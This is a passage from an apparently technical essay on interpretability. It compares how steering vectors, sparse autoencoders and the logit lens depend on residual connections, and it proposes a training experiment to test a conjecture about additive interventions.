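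The three methods depend on residual connections to different degrees. Steering vectors and SAEs can work in a layer that has its own coordinates, as the example with swapped entries in the first section showed, so both could work in a plain network. The logit lens works only if the current state is in the coordinates of the output layer. It also sets all later updates to zero, which in a residual network leaves the current state to decode. In a plain network, setting the next layer's output to zero would leave nothing to decode. Hewitt's conjecture is therefore most plausible for the logit lens, although he proposed it for additive interventions.

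A direct test, which none of the studies discussed here runs, would be to train language models on the same data with different residual paths and compare how well each method works. Attention Residuals and DeepSeek-V4, described earlier, offer a starting point because they use weights that depend on the text. If additive interventions are reliable because the path is fixed, a steering vector should have less consistent effects across texts in models with these designs than in matched standard ones. If the training data and the prediction task matter more, a vector computed at the right layer should work about as well in both.
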